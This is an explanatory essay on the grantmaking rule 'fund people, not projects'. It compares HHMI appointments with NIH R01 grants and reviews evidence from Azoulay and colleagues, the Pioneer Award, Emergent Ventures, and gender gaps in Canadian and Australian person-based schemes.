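# "Fund People, Not Projects": A Grantmaking Heuristic from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to AI Safety

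## What does it mean to fund people instead of projects?

Funders who follow the rule of thumb "fund people, not projects" pick able individuals and let them decide what to work on, instead of judging specific proposals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research in the United States, made the rule famous and still calls it a philosophy in *Scientific Research*, its introduction to its programmes. Newer funders have adopted it, including the biomedical Arc Institute, the grant programme Emergent Ventures and several funders of AI safety research. The case for the rule depends on two independent claims: that a funder can recognise good people, and that freedom improves those people's work.

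In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied for a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Part of his application proposed to test gene targeting in mammalian cells, in which a piece of DNA put into a cell would find the matching stretch of the genome and alter a gene the researcher had chosen. The reviewers thought a match very unlikely and the experiments "not worthy of pursuit", as Capecchi recalls in *Gene Targeting*. NIH funded the other parts of the application, but he put almost all of his effort into gene targeting. The Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* quotes him calling this "a big gamble", because his NIH funding would have stopped if he hadn't produced strong data within four years.

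By 1984 Mario Capecchi had the data and applied again, and the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". In 2007, when he was employed by HHMI, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies (HHMI, 2007).

Capecchi's case is some evidence that freedom can lead to good research, but almost none that a funder can tell in advance who deserves that freedom. People retell the story because the gamble succeeded, and nobody collects the stories of researchers who diverted a grant and found nothing. NIH also didn't choose to back Capecchi as a person. He held an ordinary project grant and used it for work his reviewers had advised against.

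### A scale with two ends

In person-based funding, the funder chooses whom to fund mainly by judging the applicants, and grantees may later change their plan of work. In project-based funding, the funder mainly judges specific proposals and expects grantees to carry them out. Most funders weigh both the applicant and the proposal, so the difference is one of degree.

The R01, NIH's standard grant for a project that a scientist proposes, funds the project more than the person. According to NIH's *Research Project (R01)*, it is meant to support "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project". Under the current NIH call for applications, reviewers estimate how much the project is likely to influence its field. They score the importance of the research and the quality of the approach separately. They also consider the investigator's training and expertise in the overall score, but don't score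 them separately.

The slogan's best-known academic statement is *Fund people not projects*, a 2011 comment in *Nature* by John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford. He complained mainly that scientists spend so much time writing, reviewing and administering grants that they have too little left for science. He also objected that having to promise specific results pushes them towards exaggeration or dull, predictable work. He argued that funders can learn more from an established scientist's career than from a single project, which is "only a snapshot".

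Despite his article's title, Ioannidis also considers equal shares for everyone, lotteries, formulas based on citations, and short applications that state only broad goals. He classes HHMI with the broad-goals approach because its reviewers at the time assessed proposals as well as credentials. In his account, the MacArthur Fellows Program came closer to funding people, since it chose 20 to 30 a year for exceptional creativity and did not require them to justify how they spent their $500,000.

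The statistician Karl Broman, replying in *Fund people not projects?* (2011), thought that peer review largely works and that NIH already funded people in part. He wrote that prominent scientists can get sketchy ideas through review, while obscure ones face a much higher bar. If he is right, an R01 and an HHMI appointment differ less than their official criteria suggest, at least for famous scientists.

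### Six features under one slogan

Taken literally, the slogan concerns only what the funder judges. People who use it usually also mean five other things: latitude (the grantee's freedom to change what the money is spent on without asking again), the length of the term, the amount of money, tolerance of early failure, and how the funder decides on renewal.

A funder can change any of these without changing the others. It could give a promising person one year of money with no conditions, or it could commit to a single project for twenty years, such as a study that follows the same group of patients, and refuse every change of plan. Tolerance of failure is also separate from the length of the grant, since a seven-year grant with a harsh review in its second year is less forgiving than a five-year grant with no review until the end.

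A funder can give researchers freedom without judging them. Ioannidis calculated that if NIH had divided half of its $31.2 billion research budget equally among 300,000 researchers, each would have received more than $50,000 a year to use with complete freedom.

Amounts vary just as widely among flexible awards. Each year, the Packard Foundation gives about 20 early-career scientists and engineers unrestricted money for five years, and it will raise each award to $1.017 million with the 2027 class (Costa 2026, *Packard Foundation Deepens Investment in Early-Career Scientists and Engineers*). The Arc Institute gives one-time gifts of $100,000, about a tenth as much, to start ideas that traditional funders would find hard to support (Arc Institute 2025). This description suggests that Arc is backing the idea at least as much as the scientist.

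When scientists on a "people, not projects" programme do well, any of the six features could be the cause, or the funder may have chosen scientists who would have done well anyway.

### HHMI's terms and the R01

HHMI employs scientists called Investigators on long, renewable terms while they keep working at their home universities. The current appointment differs from an R01 in all six features.

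| Feature | R01 | HHMI Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder judges | Mainly the proposed project | Mainly the scientist |
| Latitude | Free choice of methods; new aims need NIH's approval | Freedom to change direction |
| Length of term | Up to five years | Seven years |
| Money | $664,005 for the average award in fiscal 2025 | About $11 million over the term |
| Early failure | Progress reports every year; further money depends on satisfactory performance | Support for a seven-year term before renewal |
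| Renewal | Open competition with other applications | Scientific review, with no limit on the number of renewals |

The R01 gives scientists more freedom than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Under NIH's *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements*, the scientist in charge may generally change the methods and approach, but a change of scope, meaning a change in the approved project's direction, aims or purposes, needs written approval first. Possible signs of a change of scope include new specific aims, switching from one animal model to another, moving to a different disease, and buying a piece of equipment for more than $25,000. The grantee first decides whether a change is big enough to count. A scientist who did today what Capecchi did in 1980 would probably have to ask for approval.

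HHMI pays its Investigators' full salary and benefits as well as their research budgets, and considers separate requests for major equipment. An R01 budget has to match the needs of the proposed project, so the dollar figures in the table are not directly comparable. The $11 million, which Harvard Medical School (2024) reported when two of its professors won appointments, covers seven years. The R01 average comes from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) and describes awards in a single fiscal year. Some of those awards carried several years' money at once, which NIH thinks helped push up the average.

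The two kinds of funding may differ most in daily life when they come up for renewal. In fiscal 2025 NIH received 42,022 applications for R01s and equivalent grants, new and renewal together, and funded 13.0 per cent of them, down from 21.6 per cent two years earlier. When an HHMI Investigator's appointment comes up for renewal, a panel instead assesses the scientist, and HHMI's scientific leadership then decides, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*.

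HHMI used to appoint Investigators for five years. The 2018 cohort was the first to get seven, the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) reported, and its members also had a guaranteed two-year transition period. For an earlier group of 26 Investigators, ASCB's *Our People* put the cost at $153 million over five years, or about $5.9 million each. Ioannidis wrote in 2011 that HHMI usually wanted only simple documentation of effort after five years and asked for results after ten. This history matters because the best-known study of HHMI's results, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, follows scientists whom HHMI appointed in the 1990s, under terms it no longer uses.

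### The Arc Institute's version

The Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical institute in Palo Alto, goes further than HHMI in some respects. Silvana Konermann, Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison founded it in 2021 with more than $650 million from donors, according to its launch announcement. Its Core Investigators hold renewable eight-year appointments. According to the institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*, each receives a guaranteed annual budget that fully supports a laboratory of up to 18 people, along with access to shared technology centres and administrative help.

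The Arc Institute's Core Investigators do not need outside grants to keep their laboratories running. Arc says in a job advertisement that it funds them fully to free them from the constraints of project-based grants. Unlike HHMI Investigators, who stay in their university laboratories, they move into Arc's own building, though they can also hold faculty posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco.

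Arc promises these scientists "complete autonomy", but it has already influenced the direction of their research by choosing which fields to recruit from. In 2025 it was looking for a Core Investigator who worked where computational biology, immunology and neurobiology meet. Recruiting by field is a judgement about the work, though a much coarser one than an R01 panel makes. The programme is also small, with nine Core Investigators in late 2025.

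NIH has begun to offer something similar inside its own laboratories. Through *Generation Discovery*, it is hiring 100 early-career scientists to lead research groups there, and it advertises less time spent applying for grants as one of the benefits.

### Why tolerance of early failure encourages exploration

Long terms and gentle first renewals are expensive, so a funder needs a reason to offer them. Gustavo Manso, one of the economists behind the HHMI study, gave one in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a worker chooses in each period between a familiar method with known odds of success and a new method with unknown odds. Trying the new method shows how good it is, so even a failure has some value because the worker learns to return to the old one. Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for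 later success.

An invented example with two periods shows the mechanism. A safe method yields 1 unit of results with probability 0.6 in each period. A new method has a 0.4 chance of being good. If it is good, it yields 2 units in every period. If it is bad, it yields nothing, and the researcher returns to the safe method for the second period. With funding guaranteed for both periods, the expected results are:

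- Safe method: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 units
- New method: 0.4 × (2 + 2) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.96 units

The new method is clearly the better choice, partly because longer funding makes riskier methods more worth trying. With only one period, the new method would need a better than 0.3 chance of being good to beat the safe one. With two guaranteed periods, anything above about 0.18 is enough, because a success brings benefits in both periods and a failure loses only the first.

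Now suppose the funder closes the laboratory after a first-period failure. The laboratory stays open with probability 0.4 under the new method and 0.6 under the safe method. A researcher who fears closure chooses the safe method, even though the new method would produce more.

Under the closure rule, the new method still produces more results than the safe one, 1.6 units against 0.96. The safe method is the better choice only if the researcher values keeping the laboratory open, for its own sake, at more than 3.2 units, which is what the safe method produces in a little over five periods. That requires a fairly strong fear of closure, but it seems plausible for someone whose students, staff and career depend on the next grant. Capecchi faced a similar choice, with four years as his first period, and took the risk, but the model predicts that many scientists in his position would not.

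A guarantee alone does not solve the funder's problem, because the worker in Manso's model can also shirk. If the funder never looks at results, an idle researcher does as well as a bold one, so the contract has to reward later success. HHMI's practice in 2011 comes close to that design, since it accepted effort at five years but expected results at ten.

The argument doesn't depend on how the funder chose the researcher. If NIH picked a risky project by ordinary peer review and guaranteed it a second funding period whatever happened in the first, the arithmetic would be the same.

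## Does funding people produce better research?

Manso's model predicts that scientists with secure funding will take more risks and sometimes make bigger discoveries. HHMI Investigators do publish an unusual number of highly cited papers, but HHMI may have picked scientists who would have done better anyway (a selection effect), or the appointment itself may have improved their work (a treatment effect). A selection effect would show that HHMI can recognise good scientists, but it would give other funders no reason to copy HHMI's terms.

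*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known attempt to separate the two effects, compared 73 HHMI Investigators appointed in 1993–95 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields.

### HHMI Investigators and early-career prize winners

The prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, were one-off grants worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still depended mainly on funders like NIH. The prize juries, like HHMI's, judged scientists rather than projects. The study therefore compares two groups of selected scientists who then worked under different funding terms.

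When HHMI appointed them, the Investigators already had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent by citations for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for this difference in two ways.

They first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from highly cited papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They dropped four Investigators whose records were too strong to compare with anyone's and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, which left 69 Investigators and 348 controls. They then gave more weight to the controls who looked most like Investigators, in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* was the control's estimated chance of appointment. A control with a 50 per cent chance therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10 per cent chance.

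The study also compared each scientist's output in 1986–94 with their output in 1998–2006, to see whether it had risen more among the Investigators than among the reweighted controls. This removes the influence of any personal quality that stays constant, such as conscientiousness.

The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages. The last column, which combines both adjustments, is the one they prefer.

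| Papers | Investigators' lead with no reweighting | Extra growth with no reweighting | Extra growth over reweighted controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 5% by citations | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% by citations | 162% | 43% | 97% |

For three years after the appointments, the Investigators and the reweighted controls published at similar rates. The rates diverged only after four to five years, so a funder that evaluated the programme in its third year would have found no benefit.

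The Investigators also seem to have explored more. The subject keywords on their later papers overlapped with those on their earlier papers about 10 per cent less than the controls' did. They also published 35 per cent more flops than the controls. A flop, in this study, is a paper that ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment date.

HHMI's renewal decisions followed the pattern that is optimal in Manso's model. HHMI ended 15.5 per cent of appointments after the first term and 28.3 per cent of the remainder after the second. A scientist's publications during the first term had no detectable effect on the first renewal. At the second renewal, each extra paper in the top 1 per cent raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, roughly twice as much as an extra paper of any kind.

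### Would the Investigators have done as well anyway?

The ideal comparison would be with scientists who narrowly missed an HHMI appointment, but Azoulay and colleagues had no data on them. They found that the Investigators' output was already rising in the years just before appointment. The raw averages suggest that most of the gap existed before appointment. By then the Investigators had published 2.3 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the prize winners, and afterwards they published about three times as many.

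José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding on his blog Nintil, doubts that reweighting can solve this problem. HHMI's panels can read a candidate's papers and judge their plans, while the study's statistical model uses only a few facts from each candidate's record. It predicted HHMI's choices poorly, scoring 0.16 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Ricón suspects that much of what the model missed was real information about which candidates were good.

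Ricón compares the controls to lucky fund managers. A hypothetical example shows how luck could bias the comparison. Suppose a steady scientist publishes eight top papers every decade, and a lucky one normally publishes four but has just published eight, so their records for the past decade look identical. If HHMI's panel can tell them apart and picks only steady scientists, while half of the matched controls are lucky ones, then over the next decade the Investigators will average eight top papers and the controls six. The appointment will seem to have raised the Investigators' output by a third even though it had no effect. Ricón points out that the controls' output of top papers fell after the appointment date, and that the paper does not explain why.

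The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Luck should start to wear off at once, yet the two groups stayed close together for three years. A delay of four to five years would make sense if the Investigators had started new lines of research that took time to produce results. It would also make sense if the panel could spot scientists who were about to become much more successful, which the paper acknowledges it cannot rule out.

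Ricón also emphasises the simpler estimate for top papers, 43 per cent, over the study's preferred estimate of 97 per cent. He writes that the preferred method is more prone to bias from trends that existed before the appointments. The study argues the reverse, since its method reweights the controls partly to find people whose output had been moving in the same way. The two figures also cover different years. The simpler estimate includes 1995–97, before the groups diverged, which would pull it down, while the preferred one leaves those years out. Both are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 8 to 92 per cent for the simpler estimate and 23 to 215 per cent for the preferred one.

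The authors' main reply to the selection story is the flops. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, those scientists should not have published more bad papers as well as more good ones. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, for three reasons:

- The authors compared flops only between the groups, without the before-and-after comparison they used for the main results.
- The Investigators published more papers of every kind. A similar comparison between the groups gives them about 25 per cent more papers in total, which could account for most of the extra flops.
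- Before any adjustment, scientists in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops each.

A further reply is that candidates did not apply to HHMI at the time. Universities nominated them and had only a few slots, so it is less likely that HHMI's scientists were later adventurous because adventurous people had been keener to apply, rather than because of HHMI's terms. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and could have nominated adventurous people for that reason. HHMI has since dropped the nomination system, and scientists now apply directly.

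HHMI's funding probably had some effect, and the delay is the main evidence for it, but the estimate that it nearly doubled the number of top papers is probably too high. If HHMI's panels chose scientists partly for strengths that the study could not measure, that would inflate the estimate.

### The Pioneer Award and its losing finalists

NIH has its own person-based scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award. It pays about $700,000 a year for five years, according to Ricón's post on Nintil, which summarises an evaluation of the award. The evaluation compared 35 scientists who won in 2004–06 with finalists who narrowly missed out, HHMI Investigators, similar scientists with R01s and a random selection of new grants. It used citation counts and 94 experts' ratings of 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

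The Pioneers and the HHMI Investigators ranked highest, at roughly the same level, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random grants. Half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1 per cent of journals, compared with 30 per cent of the matched R01 holders' papers. The experts' ratings differed even more clearly, with the top quarter of the matched R01 holders scoring about as well as the bottom quarter of the Pioneers.

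The finalists are a better comparison group than HHMI's prize winners, but they had slightly fewer citations than the Pioneers before the award. The selection panel may therefore have picked the stronger scientists or the bolder plans. The gap in top papers looked wider after the award than before it, as it would if the award had helped, though Ricón describes this as a subjective impression.

An earlier report on the award found that about 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants still pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or no funding, and 24 per cent pursued it completely. For many applicants, therefore, the award did not determine whether the research happened at all. Of the 21 Pioneers who answered questions about their projects, seven had changed what they worked on and six thought their project had failed, so at least some used their freedom and took risks.

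The Pioneers' awards were shorter and somewhat less generous than the HHMI Investigators', but the Pioneers did about as well. That makes it harder to argue that HHMI's long, renewable appointments are necessary, although the experts rated the Investigators' papers slightly higher.

### Freedom, money and prestige came together

Even if HHMI's appointments improved the Investigators' research, freedom may not have been the reason. The appointments also brought a larger budget, the prestige of HHMI's name and regular criticism from leading scientists at HHMI's annual meetings.

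Azoulay and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that other scientists cited Investigators more simply because HHMI had honoured them. If that were the reason, citations to papers the Investigators wrote before their appointment should have jumped too. In separate work with two other co-authors, Azoulay had found only a very modest rise.

Better students may be part of the explanation. The 73 Investigators trained 83 future winners of the same early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each, while the 393 controls trained 90, an average of 0.2 each. The authors think that talented young researchers who wanted to do exploratory work probably sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the benefit came from moving good people between laboratories, and extending the programme to everyone could not reproduce that part of the benefit.

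Some evidence suggests that NIH's project review discouraged the kind of work the Investigators did. Between 2003 and 2008, the Investigators applied for fewer R01s than the controls, an average of 3.2 each compared with 5.1, and NIH's reviewers gave their applications worse scores. The paper concludes that NIH review crowds out exploration, but also mentions that scientists with HHMI money may have put less effort into their NIH applications.

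The study cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. HHMI Investigators had more of both, and it included no scientists with HHMI's budget under R01 conditions, or with R01 money and HHMI's freedom.

### Results per dollar

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI Investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. They argue that papers per dollar may be a poor measure if really creative ideas are scarce, because extra money wouldn't buy many more of them.

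To compare output for the same money, the Pioneer evaluators drew 30 random portfolios of R01s, each costing as much as the Pioneer awards. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers, about half as many as the same money would have produced through random R01s. Most of the random portfolios also received more citations in total. The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those from the random portfolios, but Ricón notes that the evaluators gave no per-dollar figure for top papers, the figure a funder of exceptional scientists would most want.

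Whether the Pioneer Award was good value therefore depends on how much more a top paper is worth than an ordinary one. A funder that wants the most papers or citations in total should prefer R01s. It could reasonably prefer the Pioneer Award if it thinks a handful of papers drive most progress, but that choice would rest more on its belief about science than on the evaluation.

Senior scientists in NIH's own laboratories have their performance reviewed by outside boards, usually every four years, instead of applying for grants. This is closer to person-based funding than an R01 is. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,594 grants for this in-house research with 97,054 for research at universities and other outside institutions, all from 2009–19. It adjusted for topic and for differences between investigators, and found that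 outside research cost less per paper and per citation. In-house research cost less per citation from clinical studies, a measure closer to NIH's aim of improving health.

The result held in a comparison that paired each in-house grant with a similar outside one, and in another that added 30 per cent to the outside grants' overheads to allow for costs that universities pay themselves. The long in-house projects were less focused on humans than the long outside ones, so the idea that in-house scientists got this result by doing more research on humans didn't fit the data.

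The comparison doesn't show that freedom caused the clinical result. NIH can hire scientists whose interests already match its goals, which Zheng and colleagues suggest as a possible cause but did not test. In-house scientists also have no teaching duties. The comparison is more useful as a warning about measurement, since which kind of funding looks better in the same set of grants depends on which citations one counts.

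A funder could also expand such schemes only so far. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply beyond scientists of exceptional promise. HHMI's detailed feedback takes elite reviewers a lot of time, and its quality might fall if the programme grew quickly.

### Do longer or larger grants encourage risk?

An experiment could separate the effects of the features that HHMI combines, but real grants are too expensive to hand out at random in large numbers, so Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical ones in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 US institutions how a surprise grant would change their research, and randomly varied the grant's size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes from a list of five, which included taking on riskier projects, working faster,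 moving in new directions and expanding current projects.

Each professor considered a randomly assigned grant, so differences in their answers can't come from a funder's choice of people. On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects. Only tenured professors became more likely to do so. For each 2.7-fold increase in grant length, the effect was about ten percentage points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. For an extension from five years to seven, like the one HHMI made to its appointments, that gap would be only about three points.

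This fits Manso's model, since a grant is only part of a scientist's security. An untenured professor with a seven-year grant may still lose the job in year four, so the funder's tolerance of failure is of limited use if the university does not share it. Myers and Tham think their finding is consistent with the HHMI study, since Investigators were elite scientists who already had tenure or were clearly on the way to it.

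Doubling the size of a grant made professors about two points more likely to expand their current projects and about one point less likely to move in new directions, though the second result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Professors also valued money far more than time, and would give up only about $57,000 of an average $782,000 grant for an extra year to spend it.

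Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably affect who applies more than how the winners work. Changing a grant's length or amount by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted any choice of strategy by only one or two points.

Their experiment is a weak test of latitude, however. Every imaginary grant let professors spend the money on any research project, so the answers cannot show what happens when a funder gives or withholds that freedom. The professors also imagined adding one grant to their existing funding, while an HHMI appointment changes most of a laboratory's finances. Only 3.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey, although their grants and publications were similar to those of the people who did not.

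### Studies under way in Britain

Two British projects may provide better evidence. One is "People or Projects", in which Ohid Yaqub of the University of Sussex is leading a study of how different styles of funding affect researchers and their output. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced the study's grant in *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025). The UK government describes the wider programme as a £5 million call for 23 projects, which it funded jointly with Open Philanthropy. Yaqub had apparently published no results by early December 2026.

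In the other project, "Tracking stars and unicorns", Rosa Filgueira and her colleagues will use UKRI's records of successful and unsuccessful applications, according to UKRI's *Data for Metascience successful research projects* (2025). They plan to follow the careers of both groups of applicants and estimate the return on funding individuals through fellowships. If the records show who narrowly missed a fellowship, the researchers could compare fellows with runners-up, which was impossible in the HHMI study.

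## How do funders pick people, and whom do they miss?

The dispute over HHMI's results is partly about whether its panels could see something in candidates that publication records did not show. A funder can choose people by asking a panel to score each applicant's track record or by trusting one person's judgement. Australia's large Investigator Grants scheme uses panel scores, while Emergent Ventures relies on the judgement of the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs it.

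### Scoring track records in Australia

The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the Australian government's funder of health research, awards Investigator Grants at five career levels. NHMRC's *Investigator Grants 2027 Guidelines* (2026) let holders follow new directions as they arise instead of keeping to a specific project. Senior holders receive A$400,000 a year for research and the most junior A$75,000. NHMRC also contributes to their salaries if they need it.

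NHMRC's *Proposed Investigator Grants 2026 score descriptor appendix* bases 70 per cent of an applicant's score on track record: 35 points for publications, 20 for research impact and 15 for leadership. The other 30 points are for the knowledge that the proposed research would add. Only past achievements count towards the track record, and reviewers must judge them "relative to opportunity", allowing for career stage, career breaks and other circumstances.

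NHMRC tries to get five reviewers for each application (*Investigator Grants 2026 Peer Review Guidelines*, 2025). The reviewers score it separately and are not allowed to discuss it with one another. NHMRC then calculates an overall score to three decimal places and ranks the applications. Every applicant gets written feedback and can complain about the process. In the 2026 round, NHMRC funded 234 of 1,894 applications, or 12.4 per cent, at an average of about A$1.84 million each (*2026 Investigator Grants Outcomes Snapshot*).

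### One person's judgement at Emergent Ventures

Cowen runs Emergent Ventures from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He has described the process in an interview, Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, and in a questionnaire for economists looking for funding:

1. Most people hear of the programme by word of mouth. Cowen deliberately doesn't advertise, "to avoid being inundated", and people recommend projects to him almost every day, usually previous winners.
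2. Applicants write a short proposal, which was 1,500 words when the programme began.
3. Cowen reads every proposal himself and sometimes asks follow-up questions.
4. He sends many proposals, but not all, to outside reviewers who know a technical field better than he does.
5. He decides alone, without a committee, and tries to reply quickly. People he turns down get no feedback, but they can apply again.

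The first winners included an economics student who needed a small travel grant, a teenager in India designing brain-computer interfaces, and a centre that wanted to create a charter city. Cowen turned down some ambitious applications because they had too little detail to convince him they were feasible, and others because their field already had plenty of money. He therefore judges the project as well as the person, though he asks for much less evidence about either than NHMRC does.

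He bases much of his judgement on conversation. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, that he likes to ask people about the moral choices of characters in novels and films, because they have already rehearsed their answers about business ethics. He first noticed Shruti Rajagopalan, who now runs the programme's Indian branch, partly because of her taste in Indian classical music. He took this taste, for which an NHMRC reviewer could not award points, as a strong sign that she could handle complex systems of symbols.

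Cowen defends this way of working by arguing that staff and the need for consensus make funders cautious, and that fixed costs shut out small grants. To illustrate the first point, suppose five reviewers score two applicants out of seven, as NHMRC's do. The first gets 7, 7, 7, 3 and 3, an average of 5.4, and the second gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.8. The second applicant wins, although three of the five reviewers gave the first the top score. On the second point, if assessing an application takes $1,000 of staff and reviewers' time and one in ten succeeds, each grant costs $10,000 to award. That is tolerable for a $1 million grant, but it may be more than a travel grant is worth.

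The arrangement depends on Cowen's time, so he doesn't expect it to grow tenfold. He would rather see other people run their own versions, and suggested the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Paul Krugman.

### What a list of winners cannot show

Tony Kulesa, a biomedical venture capitalist, has called Cowen "the best curator of talent in the world". Kulesa's essay, which Cowen quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Toward a theory of Emergent Ventures*, gives four reasons for the programme's success. Cowen promotes it in a way that attracts unusually talented and earnest people. The application focuses on their ideas and ignores credentials, references and test scores. Cowen has trained his taste for decades. Finally, he encourages winners to be bolder, and they inspire later applicants. Cowen thought the account accurate overall but said it overrated him.

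Only the last of these reasons is a treatment effect, and the first has little to do with Cowen's skill at choosing between applicants. *Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation*, a reply to Kulesa, emphasises the first reason. Harvard attracts almost every strong student and relies on its admissions office to sort them, while Cowen's blog puts off most readers and keeps the few who think as he does. The programme received only about 800 applications between 2018 and May 2020, and Cowen funded around 10 per cent of them, a higher share than Harvard admits.

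Kulesa's evidence is that Cowen found talented people before top universities and biotech investors did, or found people they had missed altogether. In a passage reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Tyler Cowen, Talent Curator*, Kulesa contrasts this with lists such as Forbes's 30 Under 30, whose members are mostly well known in their fields already. Spotting overlooked talent is an achievement if the winners go on to do important work, but it doesn't show how many equally good applicants Cowen refused.

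Little more is public about the programme's recent results. An undated profile, YesPress' *Tyler Cowen*, puts the number of people funded at more than 1,000. A strong pool of applicants can make even random selection look good. Suppose 10,000 people had applied and one in 20 would do something remarkable whether or not they were funded. If Cowen had picked 1,000 at random, he would still have about 50 success stories, and about 450 more would be among the people he refused.

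The evaluators of NIH's Pioneer Award dealt with this problem by following finalists who lost. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for Emergent Ventures. Cowen told Walker that he is "not very sure" of his ability to pick the best, though he would gladly bet again on a few dozen of his winners, typically aged 14 to 20.

### The Canadian experiment

A policy change in Canada exposed a different weakness in panels. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) began to replace its traditional grants with two schemes. In the Project scheme, ideas and methods counted for 75 per cent of the score, and the applicants' expertise, experience and resources counted for 25 per cent. CIHR designed the Foundation scheme around "people, not projects". In its first stage, leadership, productivity and the significance of past contributions counted for 75 per cent of the score,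 and a one-page summary of a five- or seven-year research programme counted for the rest. Only applicants who passed that stage wrote a detailed proposal.

*Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) analysed 23,918 applications from 7,093 people between 2011 and 2016. The study adjusted for age and research field because women were more common among younger applicants and outside biomedicine.

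| Scheme | Women's success rate compared with men's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional grants | 0.9 points lower | 2.0 lower to 0.2 higher |
| Project | 0.9 points lower | 3.2 lower to 1.4 higher |
| Foundation | 4.0 points lower | 6.7 lower to 1.3 lower |

A gap of four percentage points is large when few applications succeed. The medical news site the limbic reported that, before adjustment, 12.7 per cent of men's Foundation applications succeeded, compared with 8.8 per cent of women's. *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science*, the 2018 version of the study (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues), showed that the gap also arose at the first stage, where reviewers concentrated on the applicant.

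The study is good evidence that women were at a disadvantage because of how reviewers assessed applicants, not proposals. It is weaker evidence that reviewers were prejudiced. They may have scored women lower than men with equally good records, or they may have accurately scored women whose records were thinner because they had received less money, less credit or fewer chances to lead. Witteman and colleagues had no data on publications, so they could not compare men and women with equal records. Women lose grants in either case, but training reviewers could help only if the cause is prejudice.

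CIHR also didn't assign people to the schemes at random. Established scientists could apply to the Foundation scheme only if one of their grants was due to end within certain dates. This made eligibility partly arbitrary, but eligible scientists still chose whether to apply. The estimated difference between the two new schemes is imprecise. If their estimates are independent, the published intervals imply that the Foundation gap was anywhere from slightly smaller than the Project gap to about 6.6 points larger. The comparison with traditional grants is more precise because there were many more of those grants.

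Evidence from elsewhere mostly fits the Canadian pattern. In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) put invented names on 48 real R01 proposals, so that the same proposal seemed to come from a white or black man or woman. The 412 scientists who reviewed them showed little bias. Dutch reviewers of early-career grants rated men higher as researchers but not for their proposals, according to *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women*. But in a Swiss study of 38,250 reviews, *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, women's proposals scored lower than men's, and differences in field and institution explained only part of the gap.

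After the first results, CIHR asked Foundation reviewers to take training on unconscious bias. It also guaranteed that, if the training didn't work, women would pass the first stage in proportion to their applications. Men and women had equal success rates in the next round. Because CIHR introduced both measures together, the equal rates don't show whether the training changed reviewers' judgement.

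Witteman later argued that funding "projects, not people" might reduce the barriers women face (*Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019)). The study measured who got Foundation grants but not what they did with the money. CIHR has since closed the scheme, apparently without anyone measuring whether its holders produced better science than they would have with project grants. The scheme's benefits are therefore unknown, but that is no reason to accept the gender gap, which a funder could try to close while keeping the grants flexible.

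### Australia's equal-numbers rule

In the first three years of NHMRC's Investigator Grants, 2019–21, men received about 35 per cent more grants than women and 67 per cent more money (Kelso (2022), in *Towards gender equity in Australian health and medical research funding*). The funding gap was about A$95 million a year, according to NHMRC (2022). Women outnumbered men among the most junior applicants but made up only about 20 per cent of the most senior ones. Kelso, NHMRC's head, argued that reviewers could not correct for the gender gap by adjusting individual scores, because the disadvantage had built up over whole careers.

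Since 2023, NHMRC has aimed to give half its senior grants to men and half to women and non-binary researchers. It also replaced a sliding scale of research budgets with a flat A$400,000, so equal numbers of grants would mean roughly equal money. Reviewers score applications as before, and NHMRC then applies this target to the ranked lists.

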